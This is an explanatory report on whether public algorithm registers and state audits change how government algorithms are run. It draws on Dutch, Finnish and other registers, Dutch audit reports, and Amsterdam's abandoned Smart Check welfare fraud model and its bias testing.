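# Do public algorithm registers and state audits change how algorithms are run?

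## What registers and state audits are, and how they could change an algorithm

An algorithm register is a public list in which a government body describes the algorithms or artificial intelligence (AI) systems it uses, with one entry for each system. Registers usually define "algorithm" broadly. The Dutch government, on the front page of its Algorithm Register, defines it as a set of rules that a computer follows automatically to solve a problem or answer a question, which covers a plain decision tree as well as a neural network. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020. The United Kingdom followed with a national reporting standard in 2021 and the Netherlands with a national register in December 2022. By 2024 the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, had mapped 69 registers worldwide, according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto,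 Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026). The US federal government calls its register an inventory.

State audit is much older than algorithm registers. An audit office (formally a supreme audit institution) is a state's independent public auditor. It inspects government bodies, traditionally their accounts, and reports to parliament. Some audit offices now inspect algorithms too. Registers and audits both give outsiders information about government algorithms, in the expectation that the algorithms will then be run better. Whether that happens depends on what follows publication.

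### One entry, field by field

Amsterdam checks paid parking with cars that carry cameras and read number plates. The city describes them in the national Algorithm Register under *Tax enforcement*, in an entry last updated on 13 July 2026. The entry gives the theme, the status ("In use"), the starting month (July 2022) and a contact address. The city has filed the system under "Impactful algorithms". The government explains in the register's *About algorithms* that this category covers algorithms that have legal consequences for people or sort them into classes. The entry also lists a quick privacy scan, an ethical guide and a data protection impact assessment, the written analysis of privacy risks that European law requires before risky uses of personal data.

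The next group of fields concerns responsible use. The city explains under "Goal and impact" that the cars monitor more than 190,000 parking spaces and that the software looks up each plate in a national database of parking rights. Under "Human intervention" it explains that if the software finds no right, an inspector looks at the photographs, checks that the software read the plate correctly and considers whether the driver was only loading or waiting at a traffic light. It rates the risk as low under "Risk management". The main danger is that the software and the inspector both misread a plate, and a driver who gets a wrong fine has six weeks to object through a website that displays the photographs. The last fields cover data and technique. The city deletes the plate scans of cars with a valid right within 48 hours, and the software finds the plate, adjusts the image, recognises the characters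 and blurs bystanders.

Amsterdam's entry gives no legal basis, and its "Considerations" field reads "Field not filled in". Under the Dutch interior ministry's guide for agencies, MinBZK's *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (2024), this field should cover the algorithm's advantages and drawbacks and the alternatives the agency considered. The guide's worked example is also a parking scan car. It justifies a higher chance of wrong fines on the grounds that checks are faster and need fewer staff, and that drivers can always object. Amsterdam left the field blank even though the guide offered a nearly complete answer. It was allowed to, because the website requires only basics such as a name, a status and a contact address before it publishes an entry. The ministry does not treat even those fields as strictly mandatory, since no law yet requires registration. The entry also doesn't state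 how often the software misreads a plate, which a reader would need to know to judge whether the risk is "low".

Rotterdam uses the same kind of car but describes it much more briefly in the Algorithm Register, under *Parking control*. The technical description is one sentence long, and the entire legal basis is "Common interest". Rotterdam also filed its cars under "Other algorithms", which is outside the category the register focuses on.

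Forms differ even more between countries. For *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) searched in June and July 2026 for lists with national or international coverage. They collected 8,368 records from 17 lists covering 72 countries and matched every form to a common set of 23 fields. For each field, they recorded whether the form asks for it and, if so, how often agencies fill it in.

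All the forms have fields for the system's name and the responsible organisation, 15 have one for the type of technology, and 14 have fields for a description and for whether the system is in development, in use or retired. Few have fields that would help someone challenge a system. Only the US inventory covers how a person can appeal. The Dutch and US forms cover risks, the French and Dutch forms cover legal basis, and the French and US forms cover evaluation by outsiders. These counts are probably a little low, since the tally misses the headings for risks and appeals in the template that the UK government gives its departments. Even with the UK added, most governments' forms lack these fields.

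Agencies do not always fill in the extra fields on a longer form. The US form has 21 of the 23 fields, and agencies fill in 54.9 per cent of them on average. Argentina's has five, all complete. Lists that cover the same country can also describe different systems. The UK's national list held 133 records and Public Sector Tech Watch, a European database, held 135 for the UK, but Das and Guha could confirm only six systems that appeared in both. They accepted a match only when the identifying details agreed, so the real overlap must be larger. Even so, neither list can be assumed to be complete.

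### Audit offices and the scandal that made both tools urgent

An audit office examines far fewer systems than a register lists, but in more depth. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which published its first audit of algorithms in January 2021, built a framework for this work. It covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, ethics and IT general controls, which are the basic safeguards that govern who may log in to a computer system, who may change it and how staff back it up.

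When an audit office finds a fault, it usually recommends a remedy, but it cannot order one. The reason is constitutional, since ministers answer to parliament for what their departments do. If auditors could order a minister to switch off a model, they would share responsibility for the consequences and would be judging their own decision at the next audit. So auditors publish their findings, the minister replies, and parliament decides whether to press the matter. City audit offices have the same relationship with city councils. An inspectorate, by contrast, supervises one sector, such as health care or policing, and usually sits under a ministry.

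In the Netherlands, both tools became politically urgent because of the childcare benefits scandal. Over many years the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that they repay all the benefits they had received, which drove many of them into debt. It used a risk score, an algorithm's estimate of how likely a person or case is to involve fraud or some other outcome. One input was whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship, and staff examined the applications that scored highest. The full repayment rule caused much of the financial damage, but the model helped determine which parents it affected, and parents could not find out why officials had picked them. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. Parliament passed motions asking for an algorithm register and then for a mandatory one. Computer Weekly reported that Alexandra van Huffelen, then state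 secretary for digitisation, told members of parliament that government had to set an example with its own algorithms. A Dutch bill, the *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen*, would go further by requiring a qualitative and a quantitative test of every algorithm the government uses to build risk profiles.

### How an entry could change an algorithm

The Dutch government wants citizens, organisations and the media to use its Algorithm Register to check whether the government follows the rules. This scrutiny can change an algorithm only if the agency lists the algorithm, the entry is accurate, someone able to act reads it, and the agency responds. Researchers have found problems at each of these steps.

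Few governments require agencies to list the AI systems they use. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, surveyed 36 governments and found that 35 used AI, but only three had mandatory lists and another ten had voluntary ones, according to Das and Guha. Canada released its first federal register in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, counted 409 systems in it from 42 of the government's more than 200 organisations. About 86 per cent of the systems serve the government's own staff. Chinook, a much-criticised tool that immigration officials use to process visa and permit applications, does not appear under that name, though the researchers could not tell whether the department had omitted it or described it differently. Entries seldom explain how agencies train staff to use a system or how uncertain its results are. For instance, the border agency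 has a tool that flags high-risk travellers using 28 banks of personal data, but its entry contains almost nothing on what officers do with a flag.

The information agencies publish may be wrong. The Social Insurance Bank, which pays Dutch state pensions and child benefit, uses risk profiles to choose people for checks. In the Algorithm Register, under *Prevention & enforcement*, it lists a data protection impact assessment for these profiles, but a few lines away it writes that the assessment "is still to come". One statement must be out of date, and a reader cannot tell which. Peljto and colleagues point out that the body that writes an entry typically also runs the system, and that no rule requires an independent check.

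Hopes for public scrutiny have fared worst at the third step. For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) interviewed 27 people at Dutch public bodies, oversight authorities and watchdog groups. The authorities and watchdogs, who could act on an entry, did not find the registers useful. In earlier interviews for ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), users asked first of all for fewer empty and badly completed fields.

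A reader who spots a problem needs a way to get a reply. Germany has no federal register, so Peljto and colleagues checked the two main platforms that partly fill the gap against a 2025 proposal for a national register. Neither platform lets a reader attach a question or complaint to a single entry. Agencies contribute voluntarily. The platform for the federal administration described 115 active systems in May 2026, and the fields for data protection impact assessments were empty for every system the researchers examined.

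A register could also change an algorithm even if nobody reads it. To complete an entry, officials have to find out what the system does, which law permits it and who checks its output, and they may discover something they want to fix. Nieuwenhuizen calls this a potential disciplining effect, and concludes that registers are at present a poor tool for transparency but a "meaningful box-ticking exercise" for the agencies themselves. For example, Kari Spijker, who works on algorithm governance at the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets, told Digital Government's *How to gain more insight into your own algorithms?* (2026) that registration had forced staff to ask what they counted as an algorithm and had prompted them to update and expand their internal list. This is the agency's own account, published on a government website that encourages others to register, and Spijker mentions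 no algorithm that the authority changed. An Amsterdam official told Digital Government that registration was "a starting point" and that the real work was discussing safeguards and risks.

### How an audit could change an algorithm

An audit involves more steps than a register, but people do most of them as part of their jobs. The auditors select an algorithm and obtain access, meaning permission to interview staff, read documents, inspect code and data, or run the algorithm. They make a finding and a recommendation, and the minister or agency responds. Later, the auditors or parliament check whether the minister or agency did what it promised.

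The Dutch audit of 2021 followed this course and showed some of its limits. The Netherlands Court of Audit asked every ministry for its algorithms and received many dozens, so the selection depended on which algorithms the ministries thought they had. The auditors then interviewed officials, read documents and analysed three algorithms in detail. They reported that these algorithms were not black boxes, that outsiders could analyse them, and that the government gave its own interests more weight than those of citizens. They recommended clear definitions, concrete quality requirements and continuous monitoring. The report went to parliament with the responsible state secretary's reply on 26 January 2021. Because the recommendations covered the government as a whole, it is hard to link them to a change in any one system. Later audits examined individual algorithms by name.

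Audits have an advantage over registers mainly because of who reads them. A minister has to reply to an audit report before a parliament that can summon and ultimately dismiss ministers, while no one in particular has a duty to read a register entry. But an audit office can examine only a handful of algorithms a year, and its power to inspect how they work depends on national law.

### What counts as a change, and what caused it

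An agency can respond in five ways to a critical report or an awkward question about a register entry. The examples use the parking cars and are invented.

| Response | What the agency alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | What it has written about the algorithm | The city fills in "Considerations" |
| Controls | The safeguards around the algorithm | Fewer people can modify the plate-reading software |
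| Data or model | What the algorithm works from, or how it calculates | The supplier retrains the software on foreign plates |
| Way of use | What staff do with the output | A second inspector looks at every photograph before a fine goes out |
| Withdrawal | Whether the algorithm runs at all | The city goes back to wardens on foot |

Only the last four are changes in operation. Paperwork can be valuable and may lead to one of the others, but filling in a register field does not by itself help a driver who was wrongly fined. Some responses take judgment to classify. A bias test, for example, checks whether an algorithm treats groups of people differently without justification. An agency that runs one and files the result has added a document, while an agency that repeats the test every year and must act on a bad result has added a control.

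It is easier to show that an agency changed an algorithm than to show why. Agencies replace software when a contract ends, and they drop systems after a court ruling, a newspaper investigation or a budget cut. Any of these may happen in the same months as an audit. The Dutch audit of 2021 appeared eleven days after the cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, so ministries that tightened their rules that spring had at least two reasons to do so. Auditors also tend to choose systems that already worry people, and an agency may well have changed those without an audit.

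Counting only the changes made after publication can also understate an audit's effect, because officials who know that auditors are coming may repair a fault before the report appears. Similarly, the second route for registers is the hardest to document because the change comes before the entry, and often only the officials involved know of it.

The strongest evidence that an audit caused a change is a dated decision in which the agency cites the report. It also helps if the change matches a specific recommendation, if no lawsuit or scandal intervened, or if similar systems that weren't audited carried on as before. Registers seldom supply such evidence. Amsterdam's register marks its entries for counting pedestrians and checking holiday rentals as "Out of use", and the Dutch form has a field for the month in which an algorithm stopped running but none for the reason.

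## Amsterdam and Helsinki: the first city registers

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched their registers together on 28 September 2020. The Finnish company Saidot, which sells tools that help public bodies explain their AI systems, built both. Helsinki's first entries were four chatbots and the system that manages its libraries' stock, as The Next Web (2020) reported. Amsterdam's were automated parking control, a program that analyses residents' reports of problems in the street, and a model that estimates whether someone is illegally letting a home to tourists. Meeri Haataja, Saidot's chief executive, wrote a white paper with Linda van de Fliert and Pasi Rautio to help other governments create registers, according to Amsterdam Smart City.

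The two cities had different criteria for what to register. Amsterdam included software that uses data analysis, statistics or self-learning to make predictions or decisions or to give advice. Helsinki also listed simple programs that residents might consider AI but experts would not. The Batch reported that neither city required its departments to take part. Amsterdam did require registration of sensors in public space, including those of private companies. Wray (2022) describes both schemes in *Cities confront the challenges of algorithm transparency*. In it, Douwe Schmidt, a data ethicist at the city of Amsterdam, explains that the city released its register unfinished so that academics and campaigners could comment on what was missing.

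### Floridi's welcome and the reply from Cath and Jansen

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who writes on the ethics of information, responded within months. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service* (2020), he treated a city's AI as a service like any other, for which the city is accountable to its residents. He thought the registers were a good way to provide that accountability and that other governments could learn from them.

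Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, who had studied digital welfare systems, answered him in *Dutch Comfort* (2021). They agreed that the registers could teach people something about how cities use AI, but drew much gloomier lessons from them. They called the registers "unbearably light", in a passage that Wray quotes, and warned that cities might leave out their more sensitive systems. They also warned of "ethics theatre", in which a neat public description makes AI look like ordinary office equipment and draws attention away from whether a city should use it at all, above all in welfare, where such systems had already done harm.

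The two sides disagree about what happens after publication. One expects residents to use the entries to hold a city to account, which would make a thin register a reasonable start that the city should add to. The other expects an entry to take the place of an argument about whether the system should exist, in which case more entries would not help. It therefore matters whether the cities listed their sensitive systems, and whether anyone used an entry to contest a system.

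On the first point, Amsterdam did better than critics feared. Each register had seven entries at the end of 2022. Amsterdam's included a programme aimed at people involved in serious crime and a tool for finding households at risk of poverty, while Helsinki's consisted mainly of chatbots. But Schmidt admitted that there were "a lot of hidden algorithms in the city" and that finding and describing them was harder than building the website.

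### Helsinki: nine entries and no sign of a response

In September 2026 the register's main page, the City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence systems of Helsinki*, listed nine systems. Eight are chatbots that answer questions about subjects such as parking, summer jobs, invoices and rental flats, or recommend library books. The ninth is the library stock system from the launch. The City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence register lets you see how Helsinki is augmenting services* claims that the register covers every AI system the city currently uses and that staff update it constantly. The entries carry no date of last change, so readers cannot check the claim about updates. The library system's entry describes it as introduced in May 2019 and "still in the deployment phase", which was probably true when written but may no longer be.

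Helsinki does not treat retired systems consistently in its register. The entry for Urho, a chatbot that answered questions about outdoor activities, has a notice that the service has ended, but a few lines further down the city still describes it as in use on the sports and recreation websites. Two other early entries are no longer in the register. ipsoeu's *City of Helsinki AI Register*, a catalogue page from the register's first years, lists separate chatbots for maternity clinics and health centres. A newer chatbot named Hester now covers both services, and its entry describes several knowledge bases that the city combined into one. The city probably merged the two older chatbots into Hester, but readers would need an old copy of the list to know that they had existed.

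The City of Helsinki's *Helsinki chatbot*, the full register entry for the chatbot Urho, is more candid than many longer entries elsewhere. It names a contact official and the supplier, IBM. Under "Non-discrimination", the city admits that the chatbot works only in Finnish and cannot correct spelling mistakes, which may put off non-native speakers. Staff measure the share of questions it answers correctly, but the city does not publish the figure. A resident could well act on an admission like the one about language, and in *Get to know AI Register* the city invites comments as a way to help build "human-centred AI".

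In the register and its pages about it, the city mentions no system that it changed because of a comment, and no resident, journalist or councillor who questioned a system because of its entry. The city doesn't display comments or replies, so it could have made a small correction without recording it. Urho's retirement is the only visible change, and the city gives no date or reason for it.

Helsinki is also a weak test of either view. A chatbot that misunderstands a question about parking wastes a few minutes of someone's time, which is unlikely to prompt a campaign. Mikko Rusama, the city's chief digital officer in 2022, told Wray that Helsinki had few uses of AI and that European privacy law strictly limited the sensitive ones.

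### Amsterdam: 61 entries and the rules behind them

Amsterdam's list grew much faster. On 1 January 2025 the city moved it into the national Algorithm Register, which cut the city's management costs, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026). In April 2026 the city's page there, *Municipality of Amsterdam*, had 61 entries, of which the city marked 45 as in use, five as in development and 11 as out of use. The retired systems still listed include models for finding illegal subletting and illegal passenger boats.

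The city filed 32 of the 61 under "Impactful algorithms". It left the impact assessment field empty for 11 of those, and five of the 11 are still in use. One compares faces to catch people who register with somebody else's identity document. An empty field does not prove that nobody did an assessment. For example, in the Algorithm Register's *Enforcing illegal holiday rentals*, the city left the field blank but linked to a document about the model under a separate heading for impact assessments.

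The dates suggest that staff revise the entries in batches. They last changed 58 of the 61 entries between 9 and 17 September 2025, and seven months later no entry had a more recent date. The entries for parking control and holiday rentals both give July 2022 as the starting month, although both systems were in the register in September 2020. The city gives no end date for the retired holiday rental model.

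Most of the steps that could change an algorithm happen before anyone writes its register entry. Amsterdam adopted a governance framework in 2020, with tools for checking privacy, bias and legality. An "ethics leaflet" sets out a project's purpose, risks and remedies, and stays with the project as it passes between departments. Schmidt compared it to the list of side effects in a box of medicine. The city also changed its contracts so that it now owns all data a supplier's project generates. Schmidt told Wray that this came as "quite a big shock" to suppliers, who were used to owning the data and keeping customers by doing so. Owning the data makes it easier for the city to leave a supplier, but does not by itself entitle it to inspect the supplier's code.

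Outsiders have trouble seeing the results of such checks. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) used the Dutch freedom of information law to ask the ten largest municipalities, including Amsterdam, for the impact assessments of their algorithms. Eight missed the legal deadline for a decision, and the group concluded that the cities told the public too little about the algorithms they used.

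### What the city's auditors found

In 2023 the city's audit office, the Rekenkamer Metropool Amsterdam, examined the governance framework and how it worked for three algorithms. The mayor and aldermen replied to its draft in October, stressing that the framework sufficiently addressed 49 of the 61 relevant risks and rejecting a ban on algorithms as undesirable and unnecessary (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023). Gemeente.nu, a news site for local government, summarised the auditors' conclusion more critically, reporting that the city still gave little attention to fairness, privacy and openness in both the framework and daily practice. Both accounts can be right, because a count of risks gives minor and serious ones the same weight.

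The city accepted all five recommendations and set deadlines for many of its promises. It promised to settle on one definition of an algorithm and make clear who had to carry out which bias analysis, and when. By the end of 2024 it would work out, for each existing algorithm, how to tell people individually that their data had been used. The auditors also wanted the city to fill gaps in the register and improve its quality. The city pointed to seven measures it had just announced in response to a council motion.

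Most of these promises concern documents and procedures. The one most likely to affect an algorithm was a new requirement that the aldermen themselves approve every high-risk system. The register grew from seven entries in late 2022 to 61 in 2026, in line with what the auditors asked for. The council motion and the national campaign for registration also encouraged this growth, so it cannot be credited to the audit alone.

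### Smart Check

In the months before the auditors reported, Amsterdam was piloting Smart Check, its most contested algorithm. Caseworkers in the city read each welfare application and pass doubtful ones to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check, which the city began to design in 2019, was meant to take over the first screening, send fewer people to investigators and catch a larger share of faulty applications. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, follows the project from start to finish.

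The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that largely adds up separate contributions from each input, so that staff can see what produced a score. It used 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Applications that scored above 0.56 went on to further investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies a weakness in the training data. More than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. The city also conceded that the label was open to interpretation.

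#### Objections from the people it would score

The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. City staff first presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, in the autumn of 2021. Over three meetings the council persuaded staff to use fewer variables and to drop those that could introduce bias, such as age. In March 2022 the council nevertheless asked the city to stop, arguing that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

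Hans de Zwart, a former director of Bits of Freedom who advised the city informally, argued in 2023 that correcting the model for nationality would not protect subgroups such as women with a migration background, and that a further correction for them could still leave migrant women in certain postcodes worse off. More basically, he held that a city should not use data about past behaviour to judge what a person will do, an objection no bias test could answer.

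#### Choosing a measure of fairness

To test for bias, the city had to decide what counts as equal treatment. Lighthouse Reports compares four measures and gives the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Share of the group that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flagged people whom it flags wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |
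| False positive share | Share of the whole group whom it flags wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Share of people with sound applications whom it flags | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treats non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the measures and Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate. The city chose the false positive share because it reasoned that needless investigations cause the harm and that each group should bear an equal part of that burden. It saw the false discovery rate as mostly a measure of efficiency.

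No model that wrongly flags anyone could have equalised all four. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the proportion of sound applications in each group, which is about 53 per cent for Dutch applicants and 40 per cent for the others. If the city had brought both groups to a false positive share of 13.7 per cent, a Dutch applicant with a sound application would still have faced a 26 per cent chance of a wrong flag, and a non-Dutch applicant with a sound application a 34 per cent chance. The proportions are uncertain because they depend on the judgement of investigators who may have treated the groups differently.

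#### The tests and the pilot

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The model also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The team ran the same test on the caseworkers, which few governments do before they introduce such a system. The caseworkers showed roughly the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

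To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases labelled as worth investigating, they gave more weight to Western nationalities and less to non-Western ones. Among the remaining cases, they did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between a non-Western nationality and a faulty application, and the gap in false positive shares almost disappeared. The gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct.

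The model then went live in a pilot covering nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to the city's register entry. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was hardly better at picking out applications that deserved a closer look. The bias returned in the opposite direction, against Dutch applicants and against women, who were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low, since the model had learned from cases in which problems were far more common. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

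Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop. He later said he would have found it hard to defend a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* adds that political pressure had been mounting. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The caseworkers resumed screening. The city had measured their bias but not corrected it, and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on it.

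### Whether the register played any part

None of the accounts attributes the decision to the register, and the order of events makes a large role unlikely. The city submitted Smart Check to the register in the spring of 2023, about four years after design began and close to the start of the pilot. By then the Participation Council had objected, after staff presented the plan to it in person. De Zwart had seen the city's documents in February as an adviser. City councillors heard about the project only in March, from the city, and Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that the city should have asked them instead of just informing them.

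Journalists obtained the code and several versions of the model through a public records request. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' data, so Lighthouse Reports wrote tests for officials to run on the real records and received only the totals. A register entry contains no code or results, so it would not have supported any of this work.

The audit does not explain the decision either. Alderman Groot Wassink stopped the pilot about seven weeks after the city answered its auditors, who had advised the aldermen to decide questions of fairness themselves. But he gave the pilot's results as the reason, and the city's reply to the auditors does not name the three algorithms they examined. The clearest cause is a bias test that the city designed, repeated on live cases and took seriously. The Participation Council also changed how the model ran, by changing its inputs, well before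 the public could read a register entry.

Smart Check is still in the Algorithm Register under the title *Researchworthiness*, an automatic translation from Dutch. The city marked it "Out of use" with an end date of September 2023, and last edited the entry two years later. The "Considerations" section still includes the claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and selects applications better than staff do. It also includes the city's promise to decide after the pilot whether the new method is better for residents. The entry gives readers several reasons to think the model worked, but it doesn't include the pilot's results or explain why the city dropped the model.

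This record counts against Floridi's hopes. Amsterdam listed Smart Check, one of its most sensitive systems, and linked to the privacy assessment, as he would have wished, but the people who contested the system learned of it in other ways. Muis, Schäfer and Straatman (2024), in *Applied ethics for government algorithms & AI projects*, make a similar point about Dutch government as a whole. They reviewed algorithms together with the organisations that ran them, and write of the register's "flawed promise of transparency".

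Cath and Jansen were right that an entry can reassure without informing. IJmker made a similar complaint when she told the journalists that the city's many protocols had obscured political questions, such as whether it should profile applicants at all. But Cath and Jansen's charge of theatre applies more to the entry than to the work behind it. Amsterdam published a flattering description and never corrected it, but it also ran a test that could embarrass the city, and dropped the model when the results were embarrassing.

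## The Dutch national register

The Dutch government launched the first version of its national algorithm register on 21 December 2022, according to Digital Government. Amsterdam moved its entries there in January 2025. Although no Dutch law required public bodies to join, 513 had done so by 5 June 2026, when the register held 1,450 entries (Algorithm Register, *Dashboard*, 2026).

### What belongs in the register

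Public bodies do not have to list every algorithm they run. The interior ministry's guidance divides algorithms into four categories, which the finance ministry set out for parliament.

| Category | Which algorithms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | AI systems that count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act | Software that helps assess who is entitled to a benefit |
| B | Other algorithms that affect citizens or organisations | A model that selects health professionals' applications for re-registration for extra checks |
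| C | Algorithms that a body publishes for some other reason | The public health institute's nitrogen models |
| D | Algorithms that fall under an exemption | A fraud profile that applicants could evade if they knew it |

The ministries have promised parliament that they will register algorithms in categories A and B. Registration is optional for category C, where the health ministry has registered a tool that removes duplicate WhatsApp messages.

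Category D matters most to anyone worried about a repeat of the childcare benefits scandal, because the main argument for an exemption is that people who know which details raise a fraud profile's risk score can change them. Eddie van Marum, the state secretary for digitisation, explained the exemption in a letter to parliament, the Directoraat-Generaal Digitalisering en Overheidsorganisatie's *Kamerbrief motie-Kathmann/Six Dijkstra over burgers altijd informeren als er (deels) geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2025). An agency may leave such a profile out of the register or publish an entry without the sensitive indicators. It must be able to justify the decision, but Van Marum didn't name anyone who would check it. Since January 2024, a body has also been able to explain on its own page why it publishes nothing, according to the Algorithm Register's *Release notes* (2024). The explanation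 is optional, so an outsider often can't tell an exempt algorithm from one that hasn't been registered yet.

The promise to register algorithms in categories A and B binds the ministries only politically, and other bodies even more weakly. Van Marum wrote that the ministry "encourages" those bodies to publish. The education minister wrote in a letter (Ministerie van OCW, 2025) that the independent agencies in that field are outside ministerial authority. Some of them had reported high-risk or impactful algorithms, and the minister could only urge them to register these.

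### How complete it is

The register grew from 675 entries at the start of 2025 to 1,034 in July 2025 and 1,421 in April 2026. Among the large cities, Amsterdam had 69 entries in June 2026, Utrecht 45, The Hague 43 and Rotterdam 28. Maastricht and Dordrecht had joined but published nothing, and Gouda and Roermond had not joined.

Some of the growth comes from different public bodies registering the same product. Since February 2024, suppliers have been able to provide ready-made descriptions of their products, which public bodies can adopt. Two towns that buy the same software for blacking out names in documents can therefore register it in almost the same words, so the 1,450 entries describe fewer than 1,450 different algorithms.

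Nobody knows how many algorithms Dutch public bodies use, so the exact share the register covers is unknown. Two organisations published figures in late 2024 that give some idea.

For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 organisations to list every AI system they were using or had experimented with in the past five years. All 70 replied, listing 433 systems, including 120 in use, 167 running experiments and 141 that had ended. Only 22 systems, or 5 per cent, were in the Algorithm Register.

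The full Dutch edition, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), makes clear that many of these systems did not have to be registered, so the 5 per cent is not a fair measure of the register's coverage. It also reports that about two-thirds of the systems had no direct effect on citizens or businesses. But even if all 22 registered systems had been in use, the register would have covered only 18 per cent of the 120 systems in use.

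In the survey, organisations also said they had weighed the risks of 132 of the 287 systems in use or on trial (46 per cent). They had not done so for 81 systems and did not know for the other 74. A third of the systems they rated as high-risk had no risk assessment. These figures probably overstate how well the organisations had weighed the risks, because the Court relied on their answers and did not read the assessments, some of which were quick checklists. Missing assessments also limit what a register can achieve, since an agency that has never weighed a system's risks has little to write in the entry's risk field.

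Open State, a foundation that campaigns for open government, estimated in *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024) that Dutch public bodies have 16,000 impactful algorithms. It multiplied 1,600 public bodies by an average of ten each, a rule of thumb from the developers of a Dutch human rights impact assessment. They reckoned that a small municipality has about five, a large one 20, and an agency that carries out national policy 20 to 30. On 2 December 2024 the register had 610 entries, of which public bodies had filed 286 as impactful, so Open State concluded that it covered less than 2 per cent of the total. Adding the 25 entries for high-risk AI systems, which the 16,000 also includes, still leaves the share below 2 per cent.

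The weak point in Open State's estimate is the assumption that public bodies have ten such algorithms each on average. In the summer of 2025 the health minister reported that eight parts of the ministry and its agencies had finished searching for category B algorithms (Ministerie van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport, *Brief van de Minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport*, 2025). They had found eight in total, six of them at the Dutch Healthcare Authority. If every public body had one on average, the 286 entries would have covered 18 per cent of the total. Municipalities probably have more than one each, and officials who decide for themselves which algorithms count as impactful may apply a strict standard. Even so, Open State's coverage figure is likely to be too low, perhaps by several times.

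Either way, the register was missing most of what it was meant to list. The number of entries had more than doubled by June 2026, but on Open State's estimate, 1,450 impactful algorithms would still be only 9 per cent of the total.

### Blank fields and wrong ones

The entries themselves can also be incomplete. Martin Janssen, a student at Leiden University, analysed the register when it was a few months old. In *Data quality analysis for the Dutch Algorithm register* (2023), Janssen found that public bodies had left 54.86 per cent of all fields empty. The figure was 83 per cent for Utrecht and 61 per cent for Amsterdam. Only a third of the longer texts were easy enough for an average reader, by a standard readability formula.

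Janssen also tested four kinds of field with a fixed format: dates, web addresses, email addresses and the type of algorithm. On average, public bodies had filled in only about 15 per cent of them correctly, but this figure seems to count blanks as errors. The problem in 2023 was mostly that public bodies had left fields blank. They had given no web address in 88.89 per cent of entries and a valid one in 8.55 per cent, so about three-quarters of the addresses they did give were valid.

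Janssen found one entry in which the public body indicated that its algorithm did not use the national population register, then explained in the next field that it did. Errors like this are hard to count because a program can check the format of an email address, but someone who knows the system has to read an entry to tell whether its description is true.

The interior ministry has since improved the form. It finalised the form in December 2023 and made it compulsory for new entries two months later. Editors now get an error message if they skip a required field, but old entries could stay in the old format. In December 2024, Open State counted 127 entries in which a public body had ticked a box to say it had done a data protection impact assessment, but found none that included the assessment itself.

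Checks on entries may have become weaker. Janssen describes a central team that looked over every submission before it went online. Since October 2023, entries have appeared as soon as the public body's own editor releases them. A small team could hardly vet 1,450 entries in depth, but the change leaves accuracy largely to the public bodies that write the entries.

### Deadlines, and the argument over a legal duty

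The government has set deadlines for filling the gaps and relaxed them as they approached. In July 2023 it promised that the register would be up to date in 2025 and include at least the high-risk algorithms, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2024). In 2024 the Algemene Rekenkamer understood the policy to be that all impactful algorithms would also be registered by the end of 2025.

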